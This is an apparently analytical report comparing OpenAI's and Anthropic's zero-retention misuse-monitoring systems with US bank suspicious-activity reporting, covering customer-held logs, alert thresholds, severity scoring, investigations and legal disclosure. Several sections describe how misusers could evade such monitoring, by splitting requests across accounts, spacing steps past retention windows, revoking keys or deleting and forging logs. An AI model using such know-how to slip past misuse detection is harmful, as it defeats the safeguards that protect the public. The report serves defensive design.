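OpenAI is working on these techniques. In the USENIX talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, says that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, and that customers can audit them. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, appeals, incidents and which components a customer still has to trust. Tetali describes what such systems could do, so his talk is not evidence that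 PSP already uses them.

The table separates what the two companies have documented from what they have only announced or discussed.

| Technique | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-controlled storage | Documented, in public beta | Documented, and required for ZDR with PSP |
| Customer-managed keys | Documented, optional | Documented for application state, promised in August for safety logs on OpenAI's servers |
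| Confidential computing | Not part of the September announcement | Discussed by Tetali, not part of the August preview |
| Remote attestation | Not part of the September announcement | Discussed by Tetali, not part of the August preview |

Until a provider supplies attestation, a customer knows it holds the logs and can see when the provider uses its key, but has to trust the provider about what happens to the text in between. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about PSP in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thinks the design is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, and that verification is the hard part.

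### Deleted, withheld and altered records

The provider has to trust the customer as well. Whoever administers the bank's cloud account can normally delete anything in it. Anthropic promises customers control over storage, access and encryption, and The Stack reports that customers keep the data under their own retention policies. One customer says in Anthropic's announcement that the logs go nowhere else "unless we want them to". This suggests that a customer could withhold the logs, although the statement is a testimonial and not a technical specification.

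Whether the records survive depends on the attacker. Someone who steals an API key can send requests but usually can't delete anything from the company's storage, so the evidence remains, which is an improvement on ordinary ZDR. An insider who administers the storage could erase that evidence, and a front company could erase all of its records.

An ordinary retention setting could do as much harm as deliberate deletion. Suppose an attacker spreads five steps of a project nine days apart. A 30-day window would contain at most four of them. If the company deleted its logs after seven days to save money, the window would never contain more than one, and the software would again have to judge each step separately. A provider therefore has to set a minimum retention period. Anthropic's usual 30 days for Covered Models would be a natural choice.

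Providers can detect missing records cheaply. They already count requests for billing, so a provider that processed 12,000 requests last week and finds 11,960 records knows that 40 are gone. A count would not reveal that someone had replaced a record with a harmless one. For that, the provider can use a hash chain, in which each new value depends on the current record and on the value before it:

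hₙ = H(k, hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is a cryptographic hash function and k is a secret key known only to the provider's software. If the hash used no secret key, someone who obtained the stored value could hash likely prompts until one matched. If an administrator alters or removes record 2 of 3, the software computes a different h₃ and detects the change. To let customers delete old records on schedule, the provider needs to keep only one 32-byte value per day. For a 30-day window, that is 960 bytes per customer, and it reveals practically nothing about the text.

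The name "Sealed Safety Data" suggests that Anthropic protects the records in a similar way. A seal can reveal that a record has changed, but it cannot restore a deleted one. To prevent deletion, the customer needs write-once storage. Amazon, for instance, offers a lock that stops even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date. Securities firms face the same problem, since they hold the records that regulators may later use against them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission lets brokers keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with an audit trail from which they can recreate the originals.

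Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned a lock when it announced its system. A lock would prevent customers from erasing a conversation early if an employee pasted in something they shouldn't have. Many customers would probably still accept a lock in exchange for a more capable model, because thirty days is short.

The provider also has to decide what to do when records are missing. Anthropic rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings do not meet its requirements. That check confirms that the customer has turned logging on, but not that last week's logs still exist. A stricter provider would suspend access to its most capable models until the customer explained the gap. It would need to tolerate some gaps, because storage services sometimes lose connections for innocent reasons.

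### When the customer revokes its key

A lock on the storage does not help if the customer can make the records unreadable, which it can do by withdrawing the provider's permission to use the master key. The monitoring software can then no longer decrypt the stored data keys, so it can read only the records whose data keys it still holds in memory.

A customer that suspects an intruder has broken into the provider's systems may have good reason to revoke its key, because that is the quickest way to protect its conversations. This ability is much of what makes a customer-managed key valuable. Revocation is also usually reversible. Amazon's key service, for example, waits at least seven days before permanently deleting a master key, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time.

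For misuse detection, revoking the key has the same effect as deleting the logs, except that the provider finds out at once because its next decryption request fails. The provider could keep serving the customer with per-request screening alone, as under ordinary ZDR, but an attacker who controlled the key could then switch off cross-request monitoring at will. Or it could immediately stop serving its most capable models, but then a fault in the customer's key service would also stop the customer's work. A short grace period before stopping service would limit both problems. If it lasted an hour, a brief fault would do no harm, and an attacker would gain an hour in which the provider could not consult the history. The provider would also have to keep new records safe until the key was restored, or the attacker's requests from that hour would never reach the log.

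OpenAI and Anthropic announced their systems without describing how they respond when a customer revokes a key. A customer should find out before setting up such a system, because the response determines whether revoking a key in an emergency also shuts down the customer's own products.

### Attackers who use several customers' accounts

Customer-held records work best when all of an attacker's requests pass through one customer. Anthropic argues that detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts", and a large company may have thousands of accounts whose records all go to the same storage. If an attacker uses stolen logins at five companies, each company holds only part of the evidence.

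The provider's software could, in principle, read all five stores and combine what it finds, but it would have to carry information from one customer's text, such as the capability marks that Magnet uses, into the analysis of another's. Many customers would object to that, even if the software sent out only an alert. The alert would also be hard to investigate, because each company could see only its own fifth of the conversation and might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

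OpenAI receives category and severity signals from all these customers, so it can count them together, but small attacks would be hard to see in the total. If a thousand customers together normally produce 50 low-severity cyber signals a day, the number would typically vary by about 7, so five more would not stand out. Connection data would help more. Without reading any prompts, a provider can see that the same network address has used keys from five companies, though a careful attacker would use a different address for each company.

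OpenAI did not say in its preview of PSP whether the software compares accounts at different customers. Cloud-operated versions add another barrier. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment.

Banks have the same difficulty with criminals who use several banks. US law lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits when they follow the rules, but a bank must first suspect something. Five Dutch banks went further in 2020 and set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, which searched pseudonymised payments from all five for patterns that no single bank could see. They began to scale it back in 2024 because new EU rules restricted that kind of sharing. An AI provider has one advantage over the Dutch banks because all its customers' requests pass through its own servers. It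 could add up a few broad scores as each request arrives, without opening the records that customers hold.

### Whether "zero retention" is a fair name

Under ordinary ZDR, the conversation disappears unless the customer chooses to save it, but EFS and ZDR with PSP require the customer to save it so that the provider's software can read it. Anthropic acknowledges that under EFS, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic.

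On that definition, the name is accurate for the text. The provider's staff have no copy to read, an intruder has no archive to steal from the provider, and a court order to preserve the provider's logs would cover few logs. These are most of the reasons companies asked for ZDR. The customer can also cut off the provider's access without asking, so the provider has less control than it would if it encrypted the logs on its own servers.

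The name is misleading about which records exist. Gogia says in CBINEWS that ZDR has moved the burden of keeping evidence without removing it. In the *New York Times* case, ZDR left OpenAI no logs to preserve, but a law firm that uses EFS has a month of its lawyers' conversations in its own storage, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand them from the firm. Attorney-client privilege may protect much of that text, but the firm would have to search the logs and argue that the privilege applies. An intruder in the firm's cloud account would also find the conversations, unless the firm had kept its key somewhere safer.

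"Customer-held retention" would describe these systems better. OpenAI's name for its other option, Private Retention, at least makes clear that someone is keeping the text. These systems give a company nearly everything it wants if its aim is to keep conversations away from the provider's staff, but a company that wants no copy to exist anywhere would do better with ordinary ZDR on a less capable model.

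## Setting the alert threshold when real cases are rare

Monitoring software needs a threshold at which a signal becomes an alert. A low threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent customers for review. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, ten of them malicious, and raises an alert when an account collects 12 weak flags in 200 requests. In the earlier flag-counting example, this threshold had 98 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.09 percent. The expected numbers are:

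real alerts = 10 × 0.98 = 9.8

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.0009 ≈ 900

About 1 percent of the provider's roughly 910 alerts are correct. The detector is roughly 1,100 times as likely to flag a malicious account as an innocent one, but there are 100,000 innocent accounts for every malicious one.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the number of malicious accounts, which nobody knows. With 100 malicious accounts, about 10 percent of alerts would be real. With only one, about 0.1 percent would be. A reviewer who finds 99 innocent customers in a row therefore has little reason to think the detector is broken.

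Raising the threshold would be a very effective remedy if all innocent accounts behaved alike. The table compares that case with a more realistic one, in which 1,000 of the million accounts belong to honest specialists, such as toxicology laboratories, whose work sets off 12 flags in 200 requests on average. The table uses unrounded rates, so its row for 12 flags differs slightly from the figures above.

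| Flags needed for an alert | Malicious accounts caught (of 10) | False alerts, all innocent accounts alike | False alerts, with 1,000 specialists | Share of alerts that are real, with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 | 8,130 | 8,880 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 9.8 | 915 | 1,450 | 0.7% |
| 14 | 9.3 | 76 | 395 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 8.4 | 5 | 160 | 5% |
| 18 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 63 | 10% |

At a threshold of 16 flags, ordinary customers produce about 5 false alerts and specialists about 155. A higher threshold removes ordinary customers from the queue but leaves the specialists, whose alerts are the hardest to clear.

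### When an alert is worth reviewing

A review has a definite cost, C, and an uncertain benefit. With probability p the alert is real, and the review then prevents harm worth H. On average a review gains p × H − C, while skipping it gains nothing. The provider should therefore review an alert when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

H is much smaller than the full damage of an attack, because most people who seek this kind of help would fail anyway. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion and catching one misuser lowers the chance of such an attack by 1 in 5,000. H is then $2 million. If a review costs $500, the provider should review any alert with more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being real. The average alert in the first example has about a 1 in 93 chance, well above that threshold.

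The threshold should depend on whether the weakest alert, an account that has only just reached the limit, is worth reviewing, rather than on the average. A malicious account's requests are five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one's (10 percent against 2 percent), so each extra flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by five. Leaving the specialists aside, an account with exactly 12 flags has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of being malicious, and one with 11 flags about 1 in 18,000. At these costs, 12 is the right threshold.

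The rule is impractical when the harm is very large. If H were $1 billion, a review would be worthwhile at odds of 1 in 2 million. An account picked at random already has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious, so the provider should review all one million accounts, at a cost of $500 million. No provider has the staff for that. Reviewing one alert leaves less time for the others, so a provider should rank alerts by p × H and work down the list until the reviewers run out of hours. If the alerts they don't reach regularly have a p × H far above C, the provider has too few reviewers.

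### Adding a second check

The provider can shorten the list by running a second check on the accounts that the first flagged. Suppose the second check catches 90 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. That leaves 8.8 of the 9.8 real alerts and 9 of the 900 false ones. Reviewers now have about 18 cases, half of them real, and the provider misses about one more of the ten malicious accounts.

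The provider could instead run both checks on every account and raise an alert if either one is positive. That would increase recall to 99.8 percent but produce about 10,900 false alerts, so it makes sense only if reviewing an alert takes very little effort.

The improvement from requiring both checks depends on the checks being independent, meaning that innocent accounts flagged by the first check are no more likely than other innocent accounts to be flagged by the second. Two classifiers that examine the same text would probably both flag the toxicology laboratory. If the second check also flagged half of the first check's false alerts, 450 false alerts would remain, and only 2 percent of the alerts would be real.

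A good second check therefore uses a different kind of evidence from the first. The provider might check whether the account has started connecting from a new place, or whether the flagged subject appears in the customer's vetting file. Neither requires the conversation, so a ZDR provider can use both.

### The legal threshold for banks

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the threshold at which US banks must report suspicious activity. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to disguise where it came from, or that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules. The same standard covers unexplained transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer.

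Under the "has reason to suspect" standard, a bank can break the rule without having suspected anything, if the facts it held should have made it suspicious. The regulation sets no minimum probability of a crime, so each bank has to guess what an examiner would later consider obvious.

Money services businesses, such as money transmitters and issuers of money orders, have a lower threshold. eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets it at $2,000, or $5,000 when an issuer finds the activity by reviewing records of money orders or traveller's cheques it has already sold or processed. These businesses must report within 30 days of first detecting the facts and do not get the extra 30 days a bank has to identify a suspect. When a crime needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, both they and banks must also telephone law enforcement at once.

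### How useful the reports are

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day (FinCEN, 2026), up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. It is hard to establish how many of these reports helped anyone. In 2024, GAO recommended that federal agencies develop a consistent way to track the results of their work against illicit finance.

Much of the critics' evidence comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of the trade group's member banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of SARs. These figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led to follow-up by law enforcement, although this is a rough estimate because it multiplies a median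 by an overall ratio. The banks did little better with customers they had already rated high-risk. They filed SARs on a median of about 6 percent of those customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent.

But follow-up inquiries are a poor measure of how often investigators use banks' reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted nearly 64 million searches in fiscal 2025, most of them through federal agencies' own systems. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched the data in 94 percent of their cases. About 12 percent of the investigations they opened that year began with a report from a financial institution, and nine in ten of those reports were suspicious activity reports.

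The FBI linked SARs or CTRs to 47.6 percent of its active organised-crime drug investigations, but to only 15.1 percent of its international terrorism investigations. Terrorism is the closest of the FBI's categories to catastrophic AI misuse, and it had the lowest share of the five that FinCEN lists. A link does not show that the report helped the investigation. In FinCEN's user survey, 91 percent of those who searched the data found it valuable for detecting or deterring crime, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

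The two sets of figures can both be true if investigators use SARs mostly as an archive. A report that nobody opens this year may matter in three years, when its subject's name comes up in another case. This defence of over-reporting is much weaker for an AI provider under ZDR. A SAR describes what happened, and the bank keeps the supporting documents for five years. An old ZDR alert may contain only an account, a date and a score, so an investigator will learn very little from it.

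### Why banks report too much

Critics say banks file many SARs to protect themselves. Greg Baer, then president of The Clearing House, a banking association, told senators that law enforcement followed up on fewer than 10 percent of SARs in any way, and that missteps had "draconian consequences" for banks (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). People outside banking also want reform. The Clearing House's *A New Paradigm* (2017) drew on two meetings of about 60 experts, including current and former law enforcement officials.

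A bank that files a SAR pays for some staff time, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. A bank that fails to file may be fined, and it has reason to fear this, since FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. When the bank applies the review rule, it therefore compares the cost of filing with p × the fine, while society would want it to use p × the harm prevented. If filing costs $200 and the bank fears a $10 million fine, filing is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 50,000. The bank also ignores the time investigators spend searching through the reports.

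In 2007 Előd Takáts, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, modelled banks' reporting of suspected money laundering as a "crying wolf" problem. In his model, raising the fines for failing to report beyond a certain point produces more reports but less information, because investigators find it harder to pick out the real cases.

The evidence on how much defensive filing happens is weaker than the theory behind it. It comes largely from banks and their allies, and more fraud could also explain some of the growth in suspicious activity reports. In the letter that Orrick summarised, lawmakers put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year across the financial sector and complained that enforcement pushed resources into "liability mitigation".

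### Reforms and proposals since 2025

Regulators began with the paperwork. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies clarified three points without changing the rules:

- A deposit close to the $10,000 reporting limit is not enough, by itself, to require a SAR.
- A bank need not carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this suggestion as a duty to carry out such reviews.
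- A bank need not document a decision not to file.

Congress is considering higher dollar thresholds. The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports (SARs) from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000, according to Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds*. It would also raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000. A House committee approved a related bill in January 2026. Its sponsor argues that five decades of inflation have left the $10,000 threshold outdated (Rep. Loudermilk's office, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). The Treasury is also working on increases, which are meant to reduce the burden on community banks, according to PYMNTS.

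Doubling the dollar limits for both currency transaction reports (CTRs) and suspicious activity reports (SARs) would have cut CTRs by 65 percent in 2018 but SARs by only 21 percent, according to a FinCEN analysis in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering*. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they feared that higher limits would deprive them of intelligence and harm their investigations. Later IRS data support this concern, because the median CTR in the agency's criminal investigations was for only about $12,000. A $30,000 limit would therefore have removed more than half of the CTRs its investigators used.

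Other proposals address the fear of penalties directly. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that a bank with a properly established AML programme should generally face significant action only for "significant or systemic failures" (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*). The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in July (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*). FinCEN's overhaul was still a proposal in late October, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

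### Severity tiers for AI misuse

An AI provider could adopt the "reason to suspect" standard almost unchanged, along with the search for a reasonable explanation before a case goes further. Any future law on AI misuse should judge a provider's whole monitoring programme, as FinCEN now proposes for banks, because a fine for every missed case would encourage providers to report anything faintly suspicious.

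Some of the banking rules would suit AI badly. A thirty-day deadline is far too long when an attacker can use a model's answer the same afternoon, so the duty to telephone at once is a better rule to follow. An AI provider should also write down why it closed an alert, even though banks don't have to, because under zero data retention (ZDR) a two-line note may be the only record it ever has of the case.

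The dollar thresholds do not carry over, because a request for help with a pathogen has no dollar amount. A provider could instead use three ratings, each from 1 to 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** of the harm, if it happened | Damage to one organisation | Serious harm to many people or organisations | Mass casualties, or loss of a vital service |
| **Specificity** of the request | A general subject | Practical steps that also have honest uses | A chosen target, or steps with no plausible honest use |
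| **Capability** to carry it out | No sign that the user could act on the answer | Some of the skill or equipment | Everything needed, or an AI agent that can do the work |

The severity and capability ratings determine H, the harm a review might prevent, while the specificity rating mainly affects p, the probability that the alert is real. Since the rule multiplies p by H, the provider can multiply the three ratings to get a score from 1 to 27. The next table applies this method to five invented signals.

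| Signal | Severity | Specificity | Capability | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks in general terms how nerve agents affect the body | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Log only |
| A web developer asks for a tool to test many companies' sites for a known flaw | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Automatic second check |
| An amateur with basic equipment asks for practical help growing a dangerous organism | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Human review within one working day |
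| A laboratory asks for practical help with a dangerous organism that is missing from its vetting file | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Block that subject now, human review within an hour |
| An AI agent using a stolen key attacks a power company's control system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Suspend at once, then review |

Here scores up to 4 lead only to a log entry, 6 to 8 to a second check, and 9 to 12 to a human review. These cut-offs are judgement calls, and a provider would adjust them after seeing how many cases reached each tier. An account that collects 12 weak flags should go to the second check even if no single request scores above 4.

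Suspending an account before anyone has reviewed it needs special justification, because a mistake could stop a hospital's software in the middle of a working day. If a reviewer can settle the case within an hour, the suspension prevents only the harm that would have happened during that hour. A cyberattack in progress could do most of its harm in that time. Making a biological weapon would take much longer, so the provider can usually block the dangerous subject and leave the rest of the account running.

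The capability rating penalizes honest specialists, because every working laboratory would get a 3. If a laboratory has declared the organism in its vetting file, the provider can partly correct for this by lowering the specificity rating to 1, which cuts the score from 18 to 9 and reduces the response to an ordinary review. The provider could reduce the score further for routine questions that the laboratory asks every week.

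Classifiers would have to assign the ratings as each request is processed, and the provider would then store only three digits, which reveal little about the customer's work. But the ratings would reflect any mistakes the classifier makes. If someone asks why a culture keeps failing without naming the organism, the classifier might rate severity at 1, and the request would get no more than a second check.

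### How missing text raises the threshold

The 19 banks in the 2018 survey spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance. Even if they had spent all of it on alerts, each alert would have cost only about $150. Their reviewers could look at the customer's payments, whereas a reviewer with no conversation to read must work from scores, timing and the vetting file, and may have to question the customer.

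Suppose this raises the cost of a review from $500 to $2,000. Suppose also that a reviewer without the text recognises only half as many real cases, so the average harm prevented by reviewing a real alert falls from $2 million to $1 million. The chance that an alert is real must then be at least 1 in 500 to justify a review, up from 1 in 4,000. In the flag-counting example, the threshold rises from 12 flags to 14.

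The higher threshold lowers recall only from 98 to 93 percent if the attacker uses one account. But if the attacker splits the 200 requests between two accounts, the chance that at least one account triggers an alert falls from 51 to 25 percent. The higher threshold therefore mostly helps attackers who take some care to avoid detection.

A provider short of reviewers might raise the threshold much further. For years, U.S. Bank limited its alerts to suit the number of staff available to review them, and in 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million in penalties for this and other anti-money-laundering failures. An AI provider could do the same without breaking any published rule, and its figures would seem to improve, because reviewers would have fewer alerts and a larger share of them would be real.

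If reviews took less work, the provider could lower the threshold again. Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations reduces the work when a classifier has flagged the important part. Customer-held records can also reduce it, since the customer's security staff can open the conversation and may recognise a colleague's project within minutes. The customer then pays for the review, and an employee who is misusing the model may know the reviewers.

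## Investigating an alert and deciding whom to tell

Suppose the gene-therapy firm from the vetting example, which has 12 employees and zero data retention (ZDR) on a general model, triggers an alert on March 9, 2027. Within an hour, one employee's login has sent 23 requests for practical help with a group of dangerous organisms that is not in the firm's vetting file. The case scores 18 on the severity scale above, so the provider's software blocks that subject for the whole account, and a reviewer has an hour to decide what to do next.

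### What the reviewer can see

Under OpenAI's ordinary ZDR, the reviewer has no conversation to read. The record might contain the hashed code for the employee, the API key, the network address, the time and length of each request, and the classifier's ratings. The vetting file lists the firm's owners, its declared organisms and its senior scientists. Under Anthropic's ordinary ZDR, the reviewer may also have the flagged requests themselves, since Anthropic may store content to combat misuse. With customer-held records, the text is in the firm's own cloud account, where the provider's staff normally cannot read it.

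Four explanations fit the record: an honest new project, a stolen login, a rogue employee, or a firm that was a front from the start. The network address helps with only some of these. The table uses invented figures for 100 similar alerts.

| Explanation | Cases per 100 alerts | Chance of an unfamiliar address | Probability if the address is unfamiliar | Probability if the address is familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
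| Honest new project | 90 | 5% | 41% | 96% |
| Stolen login | 7 | 90% | 57% | 0.8% |
| Rogue employee | 2 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Front company | 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

An unfamiliar address makes theft the most likely explanation. A familiar one nearly rules theft out, but it barely changes the odds of an honest scientist versus a rogue colleague, from 45 to 1 to about 47 to 1, because both work in the same building and use the same software. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to learn something about the work itself.

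### What the provider can ask for

The reviewer can ask questions that don't require the firm to reveal a prompt, such as whether it has begun work on a new organism, which biosafety committee approved the work, and whether the employee behind the code was at work that afternoon. An approval letter from February, confirmed directly with the committee, would settle most of the doubt, but one dated March 10 would settle much less.

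The firm can also volunteer the conversation, if it kept a copy, but a guilty employee could edit the text before sending it.

Even without a copy, a provider could test whether the text is genuine. It could run the same version of its classifier on the submitted prompt and compare the result with the score it stored on March 9. It could also compare the prompt's length with its billing record. If the employee forged the text, they could probably match the length, because customers can see their own usage, but would find it hard to match a score the provider never disclosed. The score comparison only works if the provider keeps old versions of its classifiers and stores fairly precise scores, and three digits, each from 1 to 3, would not be enough.

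The provider can't force a firm to answer, but it can make answering a condition of ZDR, just as banks close the accounts of customers who won't explain a payment. A refusal is only weak evidence of misuse, since a company with a secret drug project has a legitimate reason to say little.

### When to restrict access

Cutting off a whole company can cause serious disruption. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, the chief executive of a company called Belo said that 60 employees lost access at once. The company received a vague message about a breach of the usage policy and could respond only through a Google form. Anthropic also has milder measures. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that it warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules, and that members of an organisation it has put on hold can ask for a review.

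For the gene-therapy firm, the provider could widen the restriction as the evidence grows:

1. It keeps the dangerous subject blocked for everyone while the review is open.
2. If the address is unfamiliar, it suspends the key and telephones the firm.
3. If the firm confirms that the employee had no reason to ask, it suspends that employee's access.
4. If the firm gives false answers or nobody replies by a deadline, it suspends the firm.

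Each of these steps may alert the person under suspicion, though the first reveals little. Filters often refuse biology questions, so a refusal looks the same whether or not anyone is investigating.

Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can follow the money. FinCEN advises banks to get such a request in writing, with a duration of no more than six months, and leaves the decision to the bank. An AI provider should be much slower to agree. One more payment through a watched account can lead investigators to an accomplice, and they may recover the money later, but nobody can take back a correct answer about growing a pathogen. If the police asked, the provider could leave the rest of the account running, but it should keep blocking such answers.

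### Secret reports and shared alerts

Federal law bars a bank, and anyone who works there, from telling a person involved in a transaction that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). A deliberate violation is punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison. The bank may still ask about the transaction, as long as it does not reveal the report. Secrecy keeps suspects from fleeing or destroying evidence, and it protects the employee who wrote the report.

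The new AI systems, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), do nearly the opposite and send alerts to the customer. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst in CBINEWS, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Eight days after that article, Anthropic announced EFS, which moved it much closer to OpenAI's position.

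The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because a bank's report is usually about the customer, while an AI provider's alert is usually about someone using the customer's account. Banks do call customers about stolen cards, since the customer is the victim.

Telling the customer is plainly right when someone has stolen its login. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated enterprise credentials. The customer can cancel a key within minutes, find out how the thief got it and check what else the thief took. It can also quickly dismiss a false alarm.

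Legal restrictions are another reason to have the customer's own staff do the review. In regulated companies, rules limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The customer's reviewers already have clearance for that material, unlike the provider's staff. Anthropic says this is why many customers insisted that the reviewer be one of their own people.

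However, the customer may be the culprit, or the culprit may be the employee who reviews its alerts. In 2001, Bruce Ivins helped analyse anthrax from one of the letters that the Justice Department later concluded he had sent. He was a natural choice because few people knew as much about anthrax. A small biotechnology firm would have the same problem, since the person best able to judge an alert about a dangerous organism may be the one who works with it.

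An honest reviewer may also have reasons to close a case too soon. The suspect might be a friend or a founder of the company, and the firm could lose its access or its reputation if the case is confirmed. Help Net Security points out that customers have to review the alerts themselves under EFS. A large bank has a security team for this, but the gene-therapy firm may have one part-time administrator.

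When a national bank files a SAR, its management must promptly notify the board of directors. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank may not tell the suspect but must tell every director who is not under suspicion. Similarly, an AI provider could require each ZDR customer to name two contacts from different departments and supply their hashed user codes in advance. An alert about one contact's code would go only to the other contact.

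That rule fails when the customer is a front company, because every contact there is part of the scheme. The provider therefore needs some information of its own, such as the category and severity that OpenAI receives, and the right to contact the authorities without telling the customer. The provider should still tell the customer by default, because stolen logins and honest projects will probably far outnumber front companies. It should make an exception when the vetting documents turn out to be false or several users seem to be working together on the same forbidden task.

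### OpenAI's Safety Retention

Safety Retention lets OpenAI's staff read a ZDR customer's flagged conversations when the company suspects a severe risk. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, and the customer's other content stays under the usual terms.

This is a narrow power. It covers only what happens after the notice, because OpenAI never stored the earlier text, and it covers only what a classifier flags. Suppose an attacker plans ten requests, one a day, and the alert comes after the sixth. If OpenAI spends two days reviewing the case and sending the notice, only the ninth and tenth requests remain. If each has a 30 percent chance of triggering the classifier, the chance of keeping at least one is

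1 − 0.7² = 51 percent

The attacker may also stop. A thief who has only an API key probably won't see the notice, and the customer can use the notice to start its own search. A rogue employee might hear of it from a colleague. The measure is weakest against front companies, the customers for whom a provider most needs it. A front company would receive the notice directly, and would know to move to another provider or ask only harmless questions until OpenAI lost interest.

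OpenAI still has good reasons to notify customers before it turns on retention. A company that sends patient data or legal advice to a model under ZDR has usually made promises to other people about that material, and it needs a chance to stop sending it before anyone at OpenAI can read it. If OpenAI could turn on retention secretly, every ZDR customer would have to assume it might already have done so, and the setting would lose most of its value even for customers OpenAI never suspected.

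OpenAI's public terms set no minimum notice period, so the notice might come a month or an hour ahead. An hour's notice would greatly improve the chance of keeping useful evidence, but an honest customer would need longer to reroute its software. The terms also don't specify who at the customer receives the notice. Sending it to a contact outside the suspect's department would help.

Delayed notice is a possible compromise. US judges can let police search a property and tell the owner later, normally within 30 days. A ZDR contract could similarly let OpenAI keep flagged content for up to 30 days before telling the customer, if someone outside the investigating team agreed that earlier notice would warn a suspect. Some law firms would refuse such a clause. Anthropic's exception already lets the company keep flagged text without specific notice.

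### What the provider could give the police

Suppose the firm replies that its biosafety committee has never heard of the project and that the employee has stopped coming to work. Under OpenAI's ordinary ZDR, the provider could tell the police who the customer is, when the 23 requests arrived and from which address, how the classifier rated them, and what the firm said, but not what the employee asked or what the model answered.

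This might still be enough to start an investigation. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed police to rely on a trained dog's alert to search a truck because the dog had done well in controlled tests. A judge might treat a classifier similarly if the provider could show how often its alerts proved correct. But a classifier screens far more innocent cases than a dog does, so most of its alerts could be false, and an alert that is right 1 percent of the time would be poor grounds for searching a laboratory. The missing employee and the false answers would probably matter more than the classifier's score.

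The police could then look for the conversation text elsewhere. A firm with customer-held records has it, and a firm that logs its own software might too. Serving a warrant on the firm could warn the suspect, so the police could instead go to the cloud company and ask a judge to forbid it from telling the firm. However, the cloud company might be able to hand over only encrypted records.

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally limits what communications companies disclose, but de Mello Barreto notes that it lets a provider volunteer information when it reasonably believes that there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury. The Act also permits disclosure with the user's consent. Companies try to obtain this consent through their terms, but lawyers often question whether that is enough. In other cases, the authorities normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant,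 depending on what they want. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) distinguishes requests for content, requests for other records and emergency disclosures. A request for a ZDR customer's content may yield nothing.

A laboratory project that needs six more months may not count as an immediate danger. A provider that wants to report such a project without waiting for a court order should therefore have a clear consent clause in its ZDR contract that covers account data and classifier results.

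### What the law requires

Federal law shields a bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) from liability under any law or contract, both for making the report and for not telling the customer. An AI provider that reports suspected weapons work has no equally broad protection. If the missing employee turns out to be ill and the committee has lost its paperwork, the firm might sue the provider for breach of contract or defamation.

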